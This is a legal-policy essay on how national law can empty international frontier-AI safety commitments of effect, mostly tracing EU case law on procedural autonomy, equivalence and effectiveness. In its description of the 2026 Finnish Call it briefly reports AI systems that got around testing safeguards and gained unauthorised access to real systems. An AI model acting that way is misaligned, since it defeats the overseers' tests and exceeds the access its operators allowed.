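# Keeping international AI safety commitments from being hollowed out by national implementation

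## How AI safety agreements depend on national law

An AI safety agreement is a commitment by governments, companies or both to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Most recent agreements concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The parties usually promise to test models before release, let outside experts examine them and report serious incidents. Governments negotiate these promises together because models cross borders easily, but each government carries them out through its own statutes, agencies and courts. A commitment can therefore be hollowed out, meaning that it stays formally in force while national rules or inaction leave it with no practical effect.

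The European Union has dealt with a version of this problem since the 1970s. EU law gives rights to people and firms in 27 countries but leaves most of the enforcement to national courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union has decided case by case how far national procedure may restrict the exercise of those rights. No agreement on frontier AI has such a court, so it is unclear how much of the EU's approach would work for AI agreements.

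### From a treaty to a developer

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds the states that join it, and a state may not excuse a breach by pointing to its own domestic law. These rules do not apply to companies, and outside a few fields, such as international crimes, international law puts hardly any duties directly on private actors. A treaty therefore affects an AI developer only through a state that has joined it and has power over the developer.

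Suppose twenty states agree that no developer may release a frontier model before an independent test. Each state will then write its own rules for carrying out the agreement. For the agreement to affect an actual release, the legislature has to pass a statute that defines which models count, who may test them and what follows if a developer skips the test. The government has to name an agency and give it the power to demand documents and staff who can understand them. If the agency fines a developer, the developer will probably go to court. If the agency does nothing, someone who fears harm from the model may go to court instead, and the judge will have to decide whether that person may sue and whether the claim is in time. National law also determines which remedy a court or authority can order for a breach, whether an injunction, an annulment, compensation or repayment.

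### How treaties enter national law

In some countries, which lawyers call monist, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law automatically. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that can bind everyone take effect once the government has published them, and courts must apply them over any conflicting statute. France also ranks ratified treaties above its statutes, provided the other side applies them too.

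Other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, are dualist, which means a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature passes an act to implement it. Even if the British government signs and ratifies an AI treaty, a British judge cannot apply it against a developer until Parliament legislates.

The United States falls in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but its courts separate "self-executing" treaties, which judges can apply at once, from treaties that need a statute first. This distinction decided *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States breached a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts must reconsider their convictions and sentences. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound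 the United States internationally but held that it was not domestic law that the Texas courts had to follow, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

The difference between monist and dualist states may matter less for AI than it first appears. Even in a monist state such as the Netherlands, a judge can apply a treaty clause directly only if it is precise enough to decide a case. A duty to "take appropriate measures" to manage AI risk is too vague for that, and states use similar language in much of their AI diplomacy. Almost every state therefore has to pass a statute to give such commitments domestic legal effect.

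### Direct effect, primacy and preliminary reference

Three features of EU law explain why the Court of Justice could intervene in national procedure at all.

An international or EU rule has direct effect if litigants can rely on it in a national court without further legislation. The leading case is *Van Gend en Loos* (1963). A Dutch company had to pay a duty of 8 percent on a chemical imported from West Germany, although the rate had been 3 percent when the treaty founding the European Economic Community came into force. That treaty forbade member states to raise customs duties on one another's goods. The European Court of Justice held that the company could invoke the ban before a Dutch court because the ban was clear and unconditional and needed no further national measure. It rejected the Dutch government's argument that only the Commission or another member state could complain of a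 breach.

Primacy is the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. It dates from *Costa v ENEL* (1964), which began when a Milan lawyer refused to pay an electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the industry. Italy argued that its nationalisation statute overrode the treaty because the statute was newer. The Court held that a state that has accepted the treaty cannot undo it with a later statute. Without primacy, direct effect would give little protection, since any parliament could cancel an inconvenient right by passing a new law.

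Both disputes reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg by preliminary reference, a procedure in which a national court asks it a question of EU law and is bound by the answer. The Court of Justice interprets the EU rule, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case. Any national court may refer a question, and a court of last resort generally must. The procedure is an important check on hollowing out because it lets an ordinary litigant in a minor case have a national rule scrutinized by a court that the national government does not control.

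The EU often legislates by directive, which sets a result that member states must reach and leaves them to write the laws. If a state fails to do so, a person can invoke the directive against the state if it is clear enough, but not against a private company. A regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, binds companies without a national statute, though it still leaves much of the enforcement to national bodies.

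### What governments and companies have agreed

The newest texts on frontier AI date from the autumn of 2026, and none of them is a treaty. (The Council of Europe's AI convention is one, but its subject is AI in general.)

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and from the President of the European Commission. More could join, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN members to explore a new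 international institution.

The Call is legally a request. Its first item calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by companies, but a company can require testing only of itself. Requiring it of competitors would take legislation, and no signatory promised to pass any. The leaders envision an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not propose giving it the power to issue orders or impose penalties.

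Stanciuc listed several of the most important countries as not having signed by 22 September: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a joint declaration by states and companies. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists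 six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

The Paris text is firmer than the Call in places. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, free from retaliation. But on liability for large-scale damage, governments only "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks. The central promise is strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which also oversee compliance. There is therefore nothing to comply with in a country that has no such authority or whose authority has adopted no standards.

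The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported. The complaint seems fair, since the declaration contains no deadlines, no penalties, no shared limit on acceptable risk and no body to check whether signatories comply. A year earlier, in a press release for the Global Call, an appeal launched at the UN, CeSIA (2025) relayed the view that fragmented national efforts will not be enough for a technology without borders and that only an international agreement can make AI safe. That is probably right, but an international agreement would itself depend on national efforts.

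The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, involves only one government. President Donald Trump signed it with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

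- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, to which the others report

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. People on the signatories' side disagreed about how much it had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation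 work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Mascellino reported that the accord itself allows that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. It might also act against an AI developer that announced outside audits and then skipped them. Enforcement would still depend on a national statute and an agency willing to use it.

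### Eight ways to empty a commitment

Even if states turned these promises into a treaty, national implementation could undermine it in at least eight ways. The examples are invented.

1. Narrow scope: a testing law covers only models trained with more computing power than any domestic developer has yet used.
2. Late or missing legislation: a government ratifies the treaty, and three years and several generations of models later it has put no bill before parliament.
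3. An under-resourced authority: six inspectors with no computing budget must review every frontier model, so they read the developers' own summaries.
4. Low penalties: the maximum fine for releasing an untested model is €500,000, which a large developer earns back within the hour.
5. Short time limits: an approval becomes final after three months, and a dangerous capability comes to light in the fifth.
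6. No standing to sue: only the developer may challenge the authority's decisions, so nobody can contest a decision not to investigate.
7. High cost or an impossible burden of proof: a hospital harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack must prove which safeguard failed, without access to the model, and must pay the developer's lawyers if it loses.
8. Secrecy or national-security bars: a ministry classifies the test results, and the court hearing the case may not see them.

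These obstacles reinforce one another. If a state has both a weak authority and strict standing rules, nobody enforces its law, because the authority does too little and outsiders cannot take it to court. Either problem would matter less without the other. Secrecy hides these failures, but some evaluation results really are dangerous to publish. The Government of the Netherlands version of the Paris text allows for this by having signatories publish only "non-sensitive" findings. It does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide what to withhold.

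### Evasion, neglect and honest difference

The same gap can have different causes. One is evasion, as when a government sets its threshold just above the models of its national champion because it wants the prestige of the treaty without the burden. Another is neglect, as when a government copies a threshold that made sense when officials drafted the bill and never updates it, or creates an authority but fails to persuade its finance ministry on salaries. Other obstacles come from general legal rules that predate AI. In England, for example, a person who wants judicial review of a public decision must usually apply promptly and within three months at most. The rule exists so that public bodies and those who rely on them can know where they stand, and other countries have struck the balance differently in good faith.

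Scholars of international law have long disagreed about why states most often break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that the usual causes are ambiguous wording, lack of capacity and the time that change takes, and that help and dialogue work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good largely because states sign treaties that require little of them. They argued that when a treaty requires real sacrifice, states are more tempted to cheat and enforcement has to be stronger. A serious agreement on frontier AI would require such sacrifice, since a state could have to restrain a company it sees as a source of both wealth and military advantage. Evasion therefore deserves more weight here than in a less demanding treaty, such as a convention on postal services.

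The remedy for weak implementation depends on its cause. Money and expertise can repair neglect, but they do little when a government wants its regulatory authority to be weak. Motive is hard to prove, and a state that is evading its commitment will describe its conduct as a resource problem or a legal tradition. The motive makes no difference to the person trying to enforce the commitment, because a three-month time limit shuts out a late claim whether the limit predates AI by decades or a ministry wrote it last year to protect a developer.

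## Procedural autonomy and the principle of equivalence

The EU's doctrine on national procedure began with two cases in which a company had missed a national time limit. The Court of Justice decided both on 16 December 1976, in nearly the same words.

### The apple and flower-bulb cases

The Court of Justice's *Rewe v Landwirtschaftskammer Saarland* (1976) concerned charges that two companies of the German retail group Rewe had paid in 1968 for plant-health inspections of apples they imported from France. In October 1973 the Court ruled that these charges amounted to customs duties, which European Community law (now EU law) forbade. That year the companies asked the agricultural chamber of the Saarland to cancel its decisions imposing the charges and repay them with interest. The chamber accepted that the charges were unlawful but refused, because the companies had missed the deadline in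 the German code of administrative court procedure. Two German courts sided with the chamber. A third, the Federal Administrative Court, asked the Court of Justice whether Community law overrode the deadline.

The companies argued that traders' rights would otherwise depend on the quirks of each legal system. The Commission told the Court that national deadlines ranged from one month to 30 years. It called this "hardly satisfactory" but still opposed the companies, since overriding the deadlines would have left such claims with no time limit. The German government added that German law was just as strict about breaches of the German constitution. When the Federal Constitutional Court strikes down a statute, decisions that have become final under that statute still stand.

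The Court of Justice's *Comet BV contre Produktschap voor Siergewassen* (1976) concerned levies on exports. Comet, a Dutch firm, had sent flower bulbs to West Germany in 1968 and 1969 and paid contributions to a Dutch trade board. The board admitted that these were illegal export duties, but Comet had missed the deadline for challenging the assessments. Comet therefore tried to deduct the money from other sums the board was claiming from it. It argued that the primacy of Community law nullifies every act that breaches it, and so gives the injured party a claim free of national restrictions.

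Both companies lost the argument. The Court held that where the Community has made no rules of its own, each member state decides which courts hear claims based on Community law and what procedure they follow. Lawyers now call this national procedural autonomy. The Court attached two limits to it:

- Equivalence: the procedure may not be less favourable than the procedure for similar domestic claims.
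- Effectiveness: the procedure may not make it impossible in practice to exercise the right. (The Court later widened this to cover procedure that makes a claim "excessively difficult".)

The Court said that a reasonable deadline respects the effectiveness limit because it gives legal certainty to both the taxpayer and the authorities. This applied even though the Court had already declared the apple charges illegal. A government could therefore keep money it had collected in breach of Community law if the people who paid sued too late, as long as the deadline was reasonable and no more favorable to domestic claims.

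Another Rewe case reached the Court of Justice five years later. *Rewe-Handelsgesellschaft Nord mbH and Rewe-Markt Steffen v Hauptzollamt Kiel* (1981) concerned "butter cruises", short boat trips from German ports on which passengers bought goods free of duty. Shopkeepers on land wanted the customs office to stop allowing the exemption. The Court held that the treaty was not meant to create new remedies in national courts, but that every existing type of national action must be open to claims based on Community law on the same terms as domestic claims. *The vigilance of individuals* (Wilman, 2014) explains that the Court has since repeated this rule with an exception, under which a new remedy may be necessary if a country's legal system offers no way, even an indirect one, to secure respect for an EU right.

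### Do the states have a right to their own procedure?

The Court first used the phrase "procedural autonomy" in 2004, long after the 1976 judgments. Academics had already been using it for over twenty years, and they still disagree about what it means. Some argue that autonomy is a power the treaties reserve to the member states, so the EU may not legislate on court procedure in general and the Court should hesitate before setting a national rule aside. Others argue that national procedure is only a default that applies until the EU makes its own rules.

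*Do Member States Have Procedural Autonomy?* (Muzsalyi, 2022) sets out the main positions. Constantinos Kakouris, a judge at the Court from 1983 to 1997, denied that procedural autonomy exists. He reasoned that a national court applying EU law acts as an EU court, so the EU may decide how it should proceed, and the states keep only the power to set up and organise their courts. Diana-Urania Galetta argues that the states do have autonomy, because the treaties give the EU no general power over procedure. Others are mainly concerned with the word. Walter van Gerven preferred to speak of the states' procedural "competence", and Sacha Prechal, who became a judge at the Court in 2010, accepts "autonomy" as shorthand for the fact that EU law must rely on national rules where it has no procedural rules of its own.

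The wording of *Rewe* gives more support to the idea of a default. The Court of Justice referred to "the absence of Community rules" and named treaty articles under which the Community could harmonise national procedures if the differences harmed the common market. Kakouris put great emphasis on the word "absence", but the judgment also uses the vaguer phrase "in the present state of Community law", which could refer to the treaties themselves as well as to legislation.

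Later practice supports the same conclusion. The EU has legislated on evidence in competition cases and on court orders in intellectual property cases. Under its data protection regulation, people can sue a supervisory authority that tells them nothing about their complaint for three months. Galetta is right that the EU's powers over procedure are piecemeal. The treaty article on civil procedure, for example, covers only cases with a cross-border element. But a state cannot claim that its procedure is off limits to the EU when the EU has already changed parts of it in several fields.

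The Court's power is wider than the legislature's. Muzsalyi agrees with the legal scholar Michal Bobek that the Court can examine any procedural rule that affects EU law if a national judge refers a question about it. Muzsalyi concludes that states have autonomy only until one of their own judges challenges it before the Court. That seems fair, although it understates how many rules no judge ever questions. The EU also has practical reasons to leave most procedure alone, since it relies on courts that the member states built, staff and pay for.

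### What equivalence compares

Equivalence requires a state to apply a procedural rule in the same way to a claim based on EU law and to a domestic claim with a similar purpose and cause of action, called the comparator. If claimants have five years to bring the domestic claim but only one to bring an otherwise similar claim based on EU law, the state has breached the principle. The principle also covers costs, standing and the choice of court.

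In Concurrences' *Principle of equivalence*, Galetta traces the rule to the general ban on discrimination and notes that most cases involve indirect discrimination. Statutes seldom explicitly give EU claims less time. More often, they set a stricter procedure for a category of claims that includes most or all EU claims.

"Equivalence" has another meaning in EU financial regulation. The European Commission assesses whether a non-EU country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as the EU's. If they do, it may issue an "equivalence decision" that gives the country's firms or exchanges easier access to the EU market. The Commission can also withdraw that access, and in 2019 it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a political dispute.

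Mutual recognition is different again. It generally obliges a member state to admit goods that can lawfully be sold in another, even if its own standards differ. The Court established this in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), another case brought by Rewe, which wanted to import a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained too little alcohol to be sold under German rules. Both ideas concern the standards of two countries, whereas procedural equivalence concerns two claims in the courts of one country. A state can therefore satisfy procedural equivalence while its safety standards are far below its neighbours'.

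### Choosing the comparator

The national court chooses the comparator, because it knows its own procedural law, and the Court of Justice gives guidance. The judge compares the claims' purpose (such as recovering a tax or compensating for a loss), their cause of action (the legal ground for suing) and other essential characteristics, such as who can be sued. If the claims are similar, the judge then asks whether the procedure for the EU claim is less favourable. The judge considers the disputed rule's role in the procedure as a whole, since a short deadline may matter less in a court that is cheap and simple to use. Four cases show how much the choice of comparator matters.

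The Court of Justice's *Rosalba Palmisani v Istituto nazionale della previdenza sociale (INPS)* (1997) involved an Italian worker whose employer had gone bankrupt in 1985, owing her wages. An EU directive required member states to guarantee such wages from October 1983, but Italy did not comply until 1992, when it issued a decree that gave workers one year to claim compensation for the delay. Palmisani sued in October 1994, well after the deadline, and pointed out that Italian law allowed five years for ordinary damages claims.

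The Italian judge suggested three comparators: ordinary damages claims, claims for social security benefits, and claims for the wage guarantee itself. The wage guarantee and social security claims had one-year time limits, like Palmisani's claim, though the judge noted differences in how those limits worked. The Court of Justice ruled out the wage guarantee because it had a different objective. It paid workers what a bankrupt employer owed them, while Palmisani wanted compensation for what the state had failed to do. Ordinary damages claims were a better match because they also compensate for a loss, but the Italian judge still had to check whether they were comparable, which depended on whether ordinary damages law allowed people to sue public authorities for the unlawful use of their powers.

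The five-year limit in *Palmisani* was at least a plausible comparator. In the Court of Justice's *Edilizia Industriale Siderurgica Srl (Edis) v Ministero delle Finanze* (1998), the claimant wanted a ten-year limit. Edis had paid 64.5 million lire between 1986 and 1992 in annual charges for staying on the Italian company register, and the Court had indicated in 1993 that such charges breached EU law. Italian law gave taxpayers three years from each payment to reclaim such charges when wrongly paid, but allowed ten years to recover mistaken payments between private parties. The Court accepted the three-year limit because equivalence does not oblige a state to extend its most favourable rule to every EU claim. The proper comparison was with other claims for repayment of the same kind of charge, which also had a three-year limit, as did claims to recover taxes that the Italian constitution forbade.

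The Commission was suspicious of the timing. It told the Court of Justice that Italy's highest civil court had previously applied such short limits only to errors in calculating a tax, and had extended them to the register charge after the 1993 ruling. Under earlier cases, a state that lost in the Court of Justice could not respond with special, less favourable rules for repaying the tax in question. The Court distinguished those cases because the Italian provision was several years older than the ruling and covered all registration charges. That reasoning gives a state considerable room to limit what it must repay, because its courts may be able to reinterpret an old deadline to cover an illegal tax even though the state cannot create a new deadline for that tax alone.

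A longer domestic limit did help the claimant in *Levez v T.H. Jennings (Harlow Pools) Ltd* (1998) at the Court of Justice. Mrs Levez managed betting shops in England. In December 1991 she took over a shop from a man who had earned £11,400 a year, but her employer told her he had earned £10,800. She learned the truth after leaving in 1993 and won equal pay back to February 1991, when she had started work. The employer invoked a rule in the Equal Pay Act 1970 that limited arrears to the two years before a claim, which cut off about seven months of back pay, worth roughly £800.

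The Court held that an employer whose deceit had caused the delay could not rely on the two-year limit if it left the employee no adequate way to claim. But the British government said she could have avoided the limit by suing for deceit in the County Court. If so, the limit did not make the EU right impossible to enforce, and the remaining question was whether it satisfied the principle of equivalence. The government argued that it did, because the same limit applied to every claim under the Act, including some unrelated to EU law. The Court disagreed. Britain used the Act to carry out its EU duty on equal pay, so comparing claims under the Act meant comparing one form of action with itself. A state therefore cannot show equivalence by putting a few domestic claims into the statute that implements EU law and using them as the comparison.

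The Court left the British judges to consider other candidates for comparison, including claims for breach of an employment contract, unlawful deductions from wages and racial discrimination in pay. None of these had the two-year limit. The judges also had to consider whether the County Court was slower and more expensive than the industrial tribunals that heard those claims. When the case returned to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, *Levez etc v T H Jennings (Harlow Pools) Ltd (No 2)* (1999) held that the two-year limit breached equivalence. Britain replaced it with a six-year limit in 2003.

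*Transportes Urbanos* (2010) involved perhaps the clearest breach of the four. A Spanish statute had restricted the VAT that subsidised companies could deduct, and in 2005 the Court of Justice found that it breached an EU directive. Transportes Urbanos had paid too much tax under the statute, but the deadline for correcting its returns had passed, so it sued the state for damages. The Spanish Supreme Court required companies to challenge the tax decision itself before seeking damages for a statute that breached EU law, but not for one that breached the Spanish constitution.

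Spanish courts justified the difference by the presumption that statutes are constitutional until the Constitutional Court rules otherwise. They reasoned that taxpayers could not be expected to challenge that presumption, whereas any taxpayer could invoke EU law directly before an ordinary judge. Direct effect, which is supposed to strengthen EU rights, had become a reason to impose an extra condition on the people who held them. The Court of Justice held that the two claims were similar because both sought compensation for a loss the state had caused, regardless of which court had found the breach. Spain therefore had to drop the extra condition for EU claims.

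*Edis* and *Transportes Urbanos* are hard to reconcile on the test's wording alone. The Court could have described Edis's claim broadly, as one to recover money paid by mistake, which would have made the ten-year limit the relevant one. It could also have described the Spanish claims narrowly, by the law breached, and Spain would have won. The criteria do not specify how generally to describe a claim, so a government defending its procedure will naturally describe the claim as narrowly as it can.

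### When equivalence demands nothing

Equivalence protects claims under EU law only as well as the state protects claims under domestic law. The deadlines of one month and 30 years that the Commission mentioned in *Rewe* could both satisfy the principle if each country applied its deadline to domestic claims too. If nobody in a country can sue a safety regulator for refusing to investigate, equivalence does not give anyone that right merely because the safety rule comes from the EU.

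The principle may also offer no protection because national law has no comparable claim. In *Palmisani*, the Court of Justice said the one-year limit would stand if ordinary Italian damages law turned out not to cover public authorities and the national judge could find no other relevant comparison. The risk is greatest for new kinds of rights, possibly including rights under a frontier AI treaty, because they are less likely to resemble an existing domestic claim.

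A better procedure may exist but be available only in another type of proceeding. Romanian law allowed people to reopen final administrative judgments that conflicted with EU law, but not civil ones. In *Târșia* (2015), a man who had paid an unlawful tax on an imported car wanted to reopen a civil judgment. The Court of Justice found no breach of equivalence. As Concurrences explains, the principle does not require the same rules for different types of proceedings.

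A state that has breached equivalence can also comply by making comparable domestic claims just as hard to bring. Spain could in principle have imposed its extra condition on constitutional claims too. This is politically difficult because it makes the government harder for its own citizens and companies to sue. That difficulty is a safeguard in tax law, where millions of people have an interest in fair procedure, but a much weaker one in a specialised field with few domestic claimants.

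Bobek argues for abandoning equivalence and judging national procedure by its effectiveness alone. His case is strong because comparators are hard to find, but *Levez* counts against it. If the County Court was open to Mrs Levez, as the British government said, the two-year limit did not breach the principle of effectiveness, and only a comparison with other employment claims could justify setting it aside.

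## The principle of effectiveness

The principle of effectiveness prohibits national procedure from making an EU right practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. This sets a minimum standard for cases where equivalence does not help because a state treats all its claimants badly.

### The test and the wider idea of full effect

A procedural rule makes a right "impossible" to use if a claimant who took ordinary care had no realistic chance to use it. The word cannot be taken literally, because every deadline makes a claim impossible once it has passed, and the Court accepted the deadlines in *Rewe* and *Comet* in 1976. A procedural rule can therefore defeat a valid claim without breaching the principle.

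Lawyers also use "effectiveness" more loosely to mean that EU law should have its full effect. Heinze (2012), in *Principle of Effectiveness*, finds this idea throughout EU law and notes that the Court used it to justify direct effect and primacy, and still uses it to interpret unclear provisions. As a standard for national procedure, it would be far stricter than the 1976 test, since almost every procedural rule stops some claims under EU law from succeeding.

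The Court has sometimes applied the stricter idea to procedure anyway. In *Simmenthal* (1978), an importer of French beef wanted Italy to refund illegal inspection fees, but under Italian law only the Constitutional Court could set aside the statute that imposed them. The Court of Justice held that any national judge must disregard a conflicting statute at once. It did not ask whether waiting for the Constitutional Court would have made the refund excessively difficult to obtain.

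Prechal and Widdershoven, in *Redefining the Relationship between 'Rewe-effectiveness' and Effective Judicial Protection*, contrast this strict approach with the "relatively mild" test from *Rewe* and admit that it is hard to understand why the Court chooses one or the other. German scholars have suggested that the strict approach applies when a national rule directly contradicts an EU rule, and the mild one when national procedure only hinders the EU rule's application. Prechal and Widdershoven reply that this explains some cases but not *Factortame* (1990), in which the Court took the strict approach to a procedural rule that stopped British judges from suspending a statute while they waited for the Court's answer.

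### Burden of proof

The phrase "excessively difficult" comes from the European Court of Justice's 1983 judgment in *Amministrazione delle Finanze dello Stato / San Giorgio*. San Giorgio, an Italian company, had paid illegal health inspection charges on dairy products it imported in the 1970s. In 1982 the Italian government issued a retroactive decree that let a company recover such a charge only if it produced documents proving that it had not passed the cost on to anyone else. If the company had sold the goods, the decree presumed that it had passed the cost on.

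Italy was reasonably concerned that a trader who raised prices to cover the charge and then received a refund would recover the same money twice. The Court agreed that a state may refuse a refund on that ground, but it rejected both the presumption and the ban on evidence other than documents. Baghrizabehi (2016), in *The Current State of National Procedural Autonomy*, explains that the importer had to convince the authorities that it had not factored the charge into its eventual retail price. Prices change for many reasons, and few companies keep a document showing what they would have charged without the tax.

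Italy applied the same rule to refunds of comparable domestic taxes, so it could argue that it had respected equivalence. The Court held that this was no defence. Italy still left the rule in place, and the Commission had to sue it, winning a second judgment in 1988.

A fair burden of proof can also become impossible to meet if someone else holds the evidence. In *Laboratoires Boiron* (2006), a French maker of homeopathic medicines sought a refund of a tax on direct sales to pharmacies. It argued that wholesalers' exemption from the tax was an illegal subsidy because it exceeded the cost of their public-service duties. The wholesalers held the figures that could prove this. As Heinze reports, the Court held that in such cases effectiveness may require the national judge to order a party or an outsider to produce documents. A hospital suing over a failed AI safeguard would need the same kind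 of order.

### Caps on compensation

Helen Marshall worked for a British health authority that made her retire at 62, although men could stay until 65. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this was sex discrimination, but it did not settle what she could recover until *M. Helen Marshall v Southampton and South-West Hampshire Area Health Authority* (1993), known as *Marshall II*.

An industrial tribunal put her financial loss at £18,405, including £7,710 in interest, and added £1,000 for injury to feelings. British law capped compensation at £6,250, about a third of her loss, but the tribunal awarded the full £19,405. The health authority appealed against the interest and paid the rest, and the case reached the House of Lords.

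The Court held that a state may choose how to remedy a discriminatory dismissal, for example by reinstatement or compensation, but that compensation must cover the whole loss. A cap fixed in advance cannot guarantee that, nor can an award without interest, because money loses value while the victim waits. According to The Independent, lawyers expected thousands of people to benefit, including more than 2,000 servicewomen whom the armed forces had dismissed for becoming pregnant. Britain abolished the cap later that year.

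*Marshall II* does not make every cap on damages unlawful. The Court based that ruling on an article of the equal treatment directive that requires states to let victims of discrimination pursue their claims in court, and in 1997 it refused to require interest on late social security payments under a different directive. It went further in a competition case, *Manfredi* (2006), in which Italian motorists sued insurers that had colluded over car insurance. Heinze notes that the Court derived a right to compensation for actual loss and lost profit, plus interest, from the principle of effectiveness itself.

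### Time limits

For a short time, the European Court of Justice came close to barring states that had failed to carry out a directive from relying on time limits at all. *Theresa Emmott v Minister for Social Welfare and Attorney General* (1991) concerned an Irishwoman with a disability and two dependent children. A directive had required equal treatment of men and women in social security from 23 December 1984, but Ireland paid her the reduced rate of benefit for married women until May 1986.

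In March 1987, in a case brought by two other Irishwomen, the Court held that married women could rely on the directive. Mrs Emmott then wrote to the minister to claim what a married man would have received. The minister replied in June that no decision was possible until the Irish High Court had finished related litigation. When she later went to court, the government argued that she was too late, because Irish rules required people to apply for judicial review promptly and generally within three months.

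The Court held that the time limit does not begin to run until the state has properly written a directive into national law, because until then people cannot know the full extent of their rights. It could have ruled for her on the narrower ground that the government had told her to wait. The broader rule removed any advantage a government might gain from delay, but it also meant that a state that had misread a directive in good faith could face claims going back decades.

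The retreat began two years later with the European Court of Justice's *H. Steenhorst-Neerings v Bestuur van de Bedrijfsvereniging voor Detailhandel, Ambachten en Huisvrouwen* (1993). Mrs Steenhorst-Neerings claimed a Dutch incapacity benefit in May 1988, after Dutch judges had found that its rules discriminated against married women. Dutch law allowed arrears for only one year before a claim, so she lost almost two and a half years of the benefit that the directive would have given her.

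The Commission argued that *Emmott* applied because the Netherlands, like Ireland, had not properly implemented the directive. The Court disagreed because the Irish rule had barred the whole action, whereas the Dutch rule only limited how far back the payments went. It accepted that officials would struggle to establish how disabled someone had been years earlier and that the scheme paid each year's claims from that year's contributions. These are sensible reasons for limiting late claims in general, but they are less convincing when the claim is late partly because the state broke the law. They also fit poorly with *Marshall II*, in which the Court had insisted on full compensation less than three months earlier.

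The European Court of Justice retreated further from *Emmott* in *Johnson* (1994). Mrs Johnson wanted a British disability allowance backdated to December 1984, and by the Court's account, the argument in the Court of Appeal had centred on *Emmott*. The Court upheld a 12-month limit on arrears, although the allowance did not depend on contributions and the Dutch argument about a scheme's annual balance did not apply. It now said that *Emmott* rested on the particular circumstances of that case, because the time limit had deprived the claimant of any chance to rely on her right.

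The Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, had summarised the governments' arguments in an opinion published on lagen.nu. The British government wanted to distinguish a state that had ignored a directive completely from one that had implemented it partly wrongly. The Irish government, which had lost *Emmott*, objected that a state could then choose to implement a directive incorrectly, which is a fair description of hollowing out.

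*Fantask* (1997) extended the retreat from *Emmott* to time limits on bringing an action. Danish companies sought refunds of registration charges that breached a directive. Denmark relied on a five-year limit and on a rule that barred refunds if neither the authorities nor the companies had known for many years that a charge was illegal. The Court rejected the second rule, which would have rewarded the state for a long-lasting breach, but allowed the five-year limit even though Denmark had not properly implemented the directive. By *Danske Slagterier* (2009), little remained of *Emmott*. A state in breach can rely on a reasonable time limit unless its own conduct caused the claimant's delay.

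The starting point of a time limit can matter more than its length. In *Manfredi*, the Italian limit might have started when the insurers adopted their unlawful practice, which customers had no way of knowing about. Heinze explains that such a rule could make it practically impossible to get compensation, particularly if the period is short and cannot be suspended. But the Court has accepted limits of about 60 days for claimants who knew their position and had time to prepare a case.

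### Arguments that nobody raised in time

Litigants often overlook EU law, or think of it too late. In two judgments of 14 December 1995, the Court considered whether a judge must then raise it unprompted, and reached opposite results.

The European Court of Justice's *Jeroen van Schijndel and Johannes Nicolaas Cornelis van Veen v Stichting Pensioenfonds* (1995) concerned two Dutch physiotherapists who objected to compulsory membership of their profession's pension fund. They did not argue that compulsory membership breached EU competition law until the case reached the Dutch Supreme Court. Under Dutch procedure, that court could hear a new legal argument only if it required no new investigation of the facts, but theirs required one.

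The Court of Justice found no breach of effectiveness. In most member states the parties to a civil case decide what it is about, and the judge intervenes only exceptionally, to protect the public interest. This prevents delay and keeps the defendant from being surprised. National judges must raise binding EU rules if domestic law allows it, but they need not go beyond the dispute and the facts the parties have put before them.

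The two judgments set out the same method for assessing a national rule, which the Court has used ever since. In practice it has four steps:

1. Establish the rule's role in the procedure, including what it prevents and at what stage.
2. Look at the procedure as a whole, from the first decision to the last appeal, to see whether the claimant had another real opportunity to invoke EU law.
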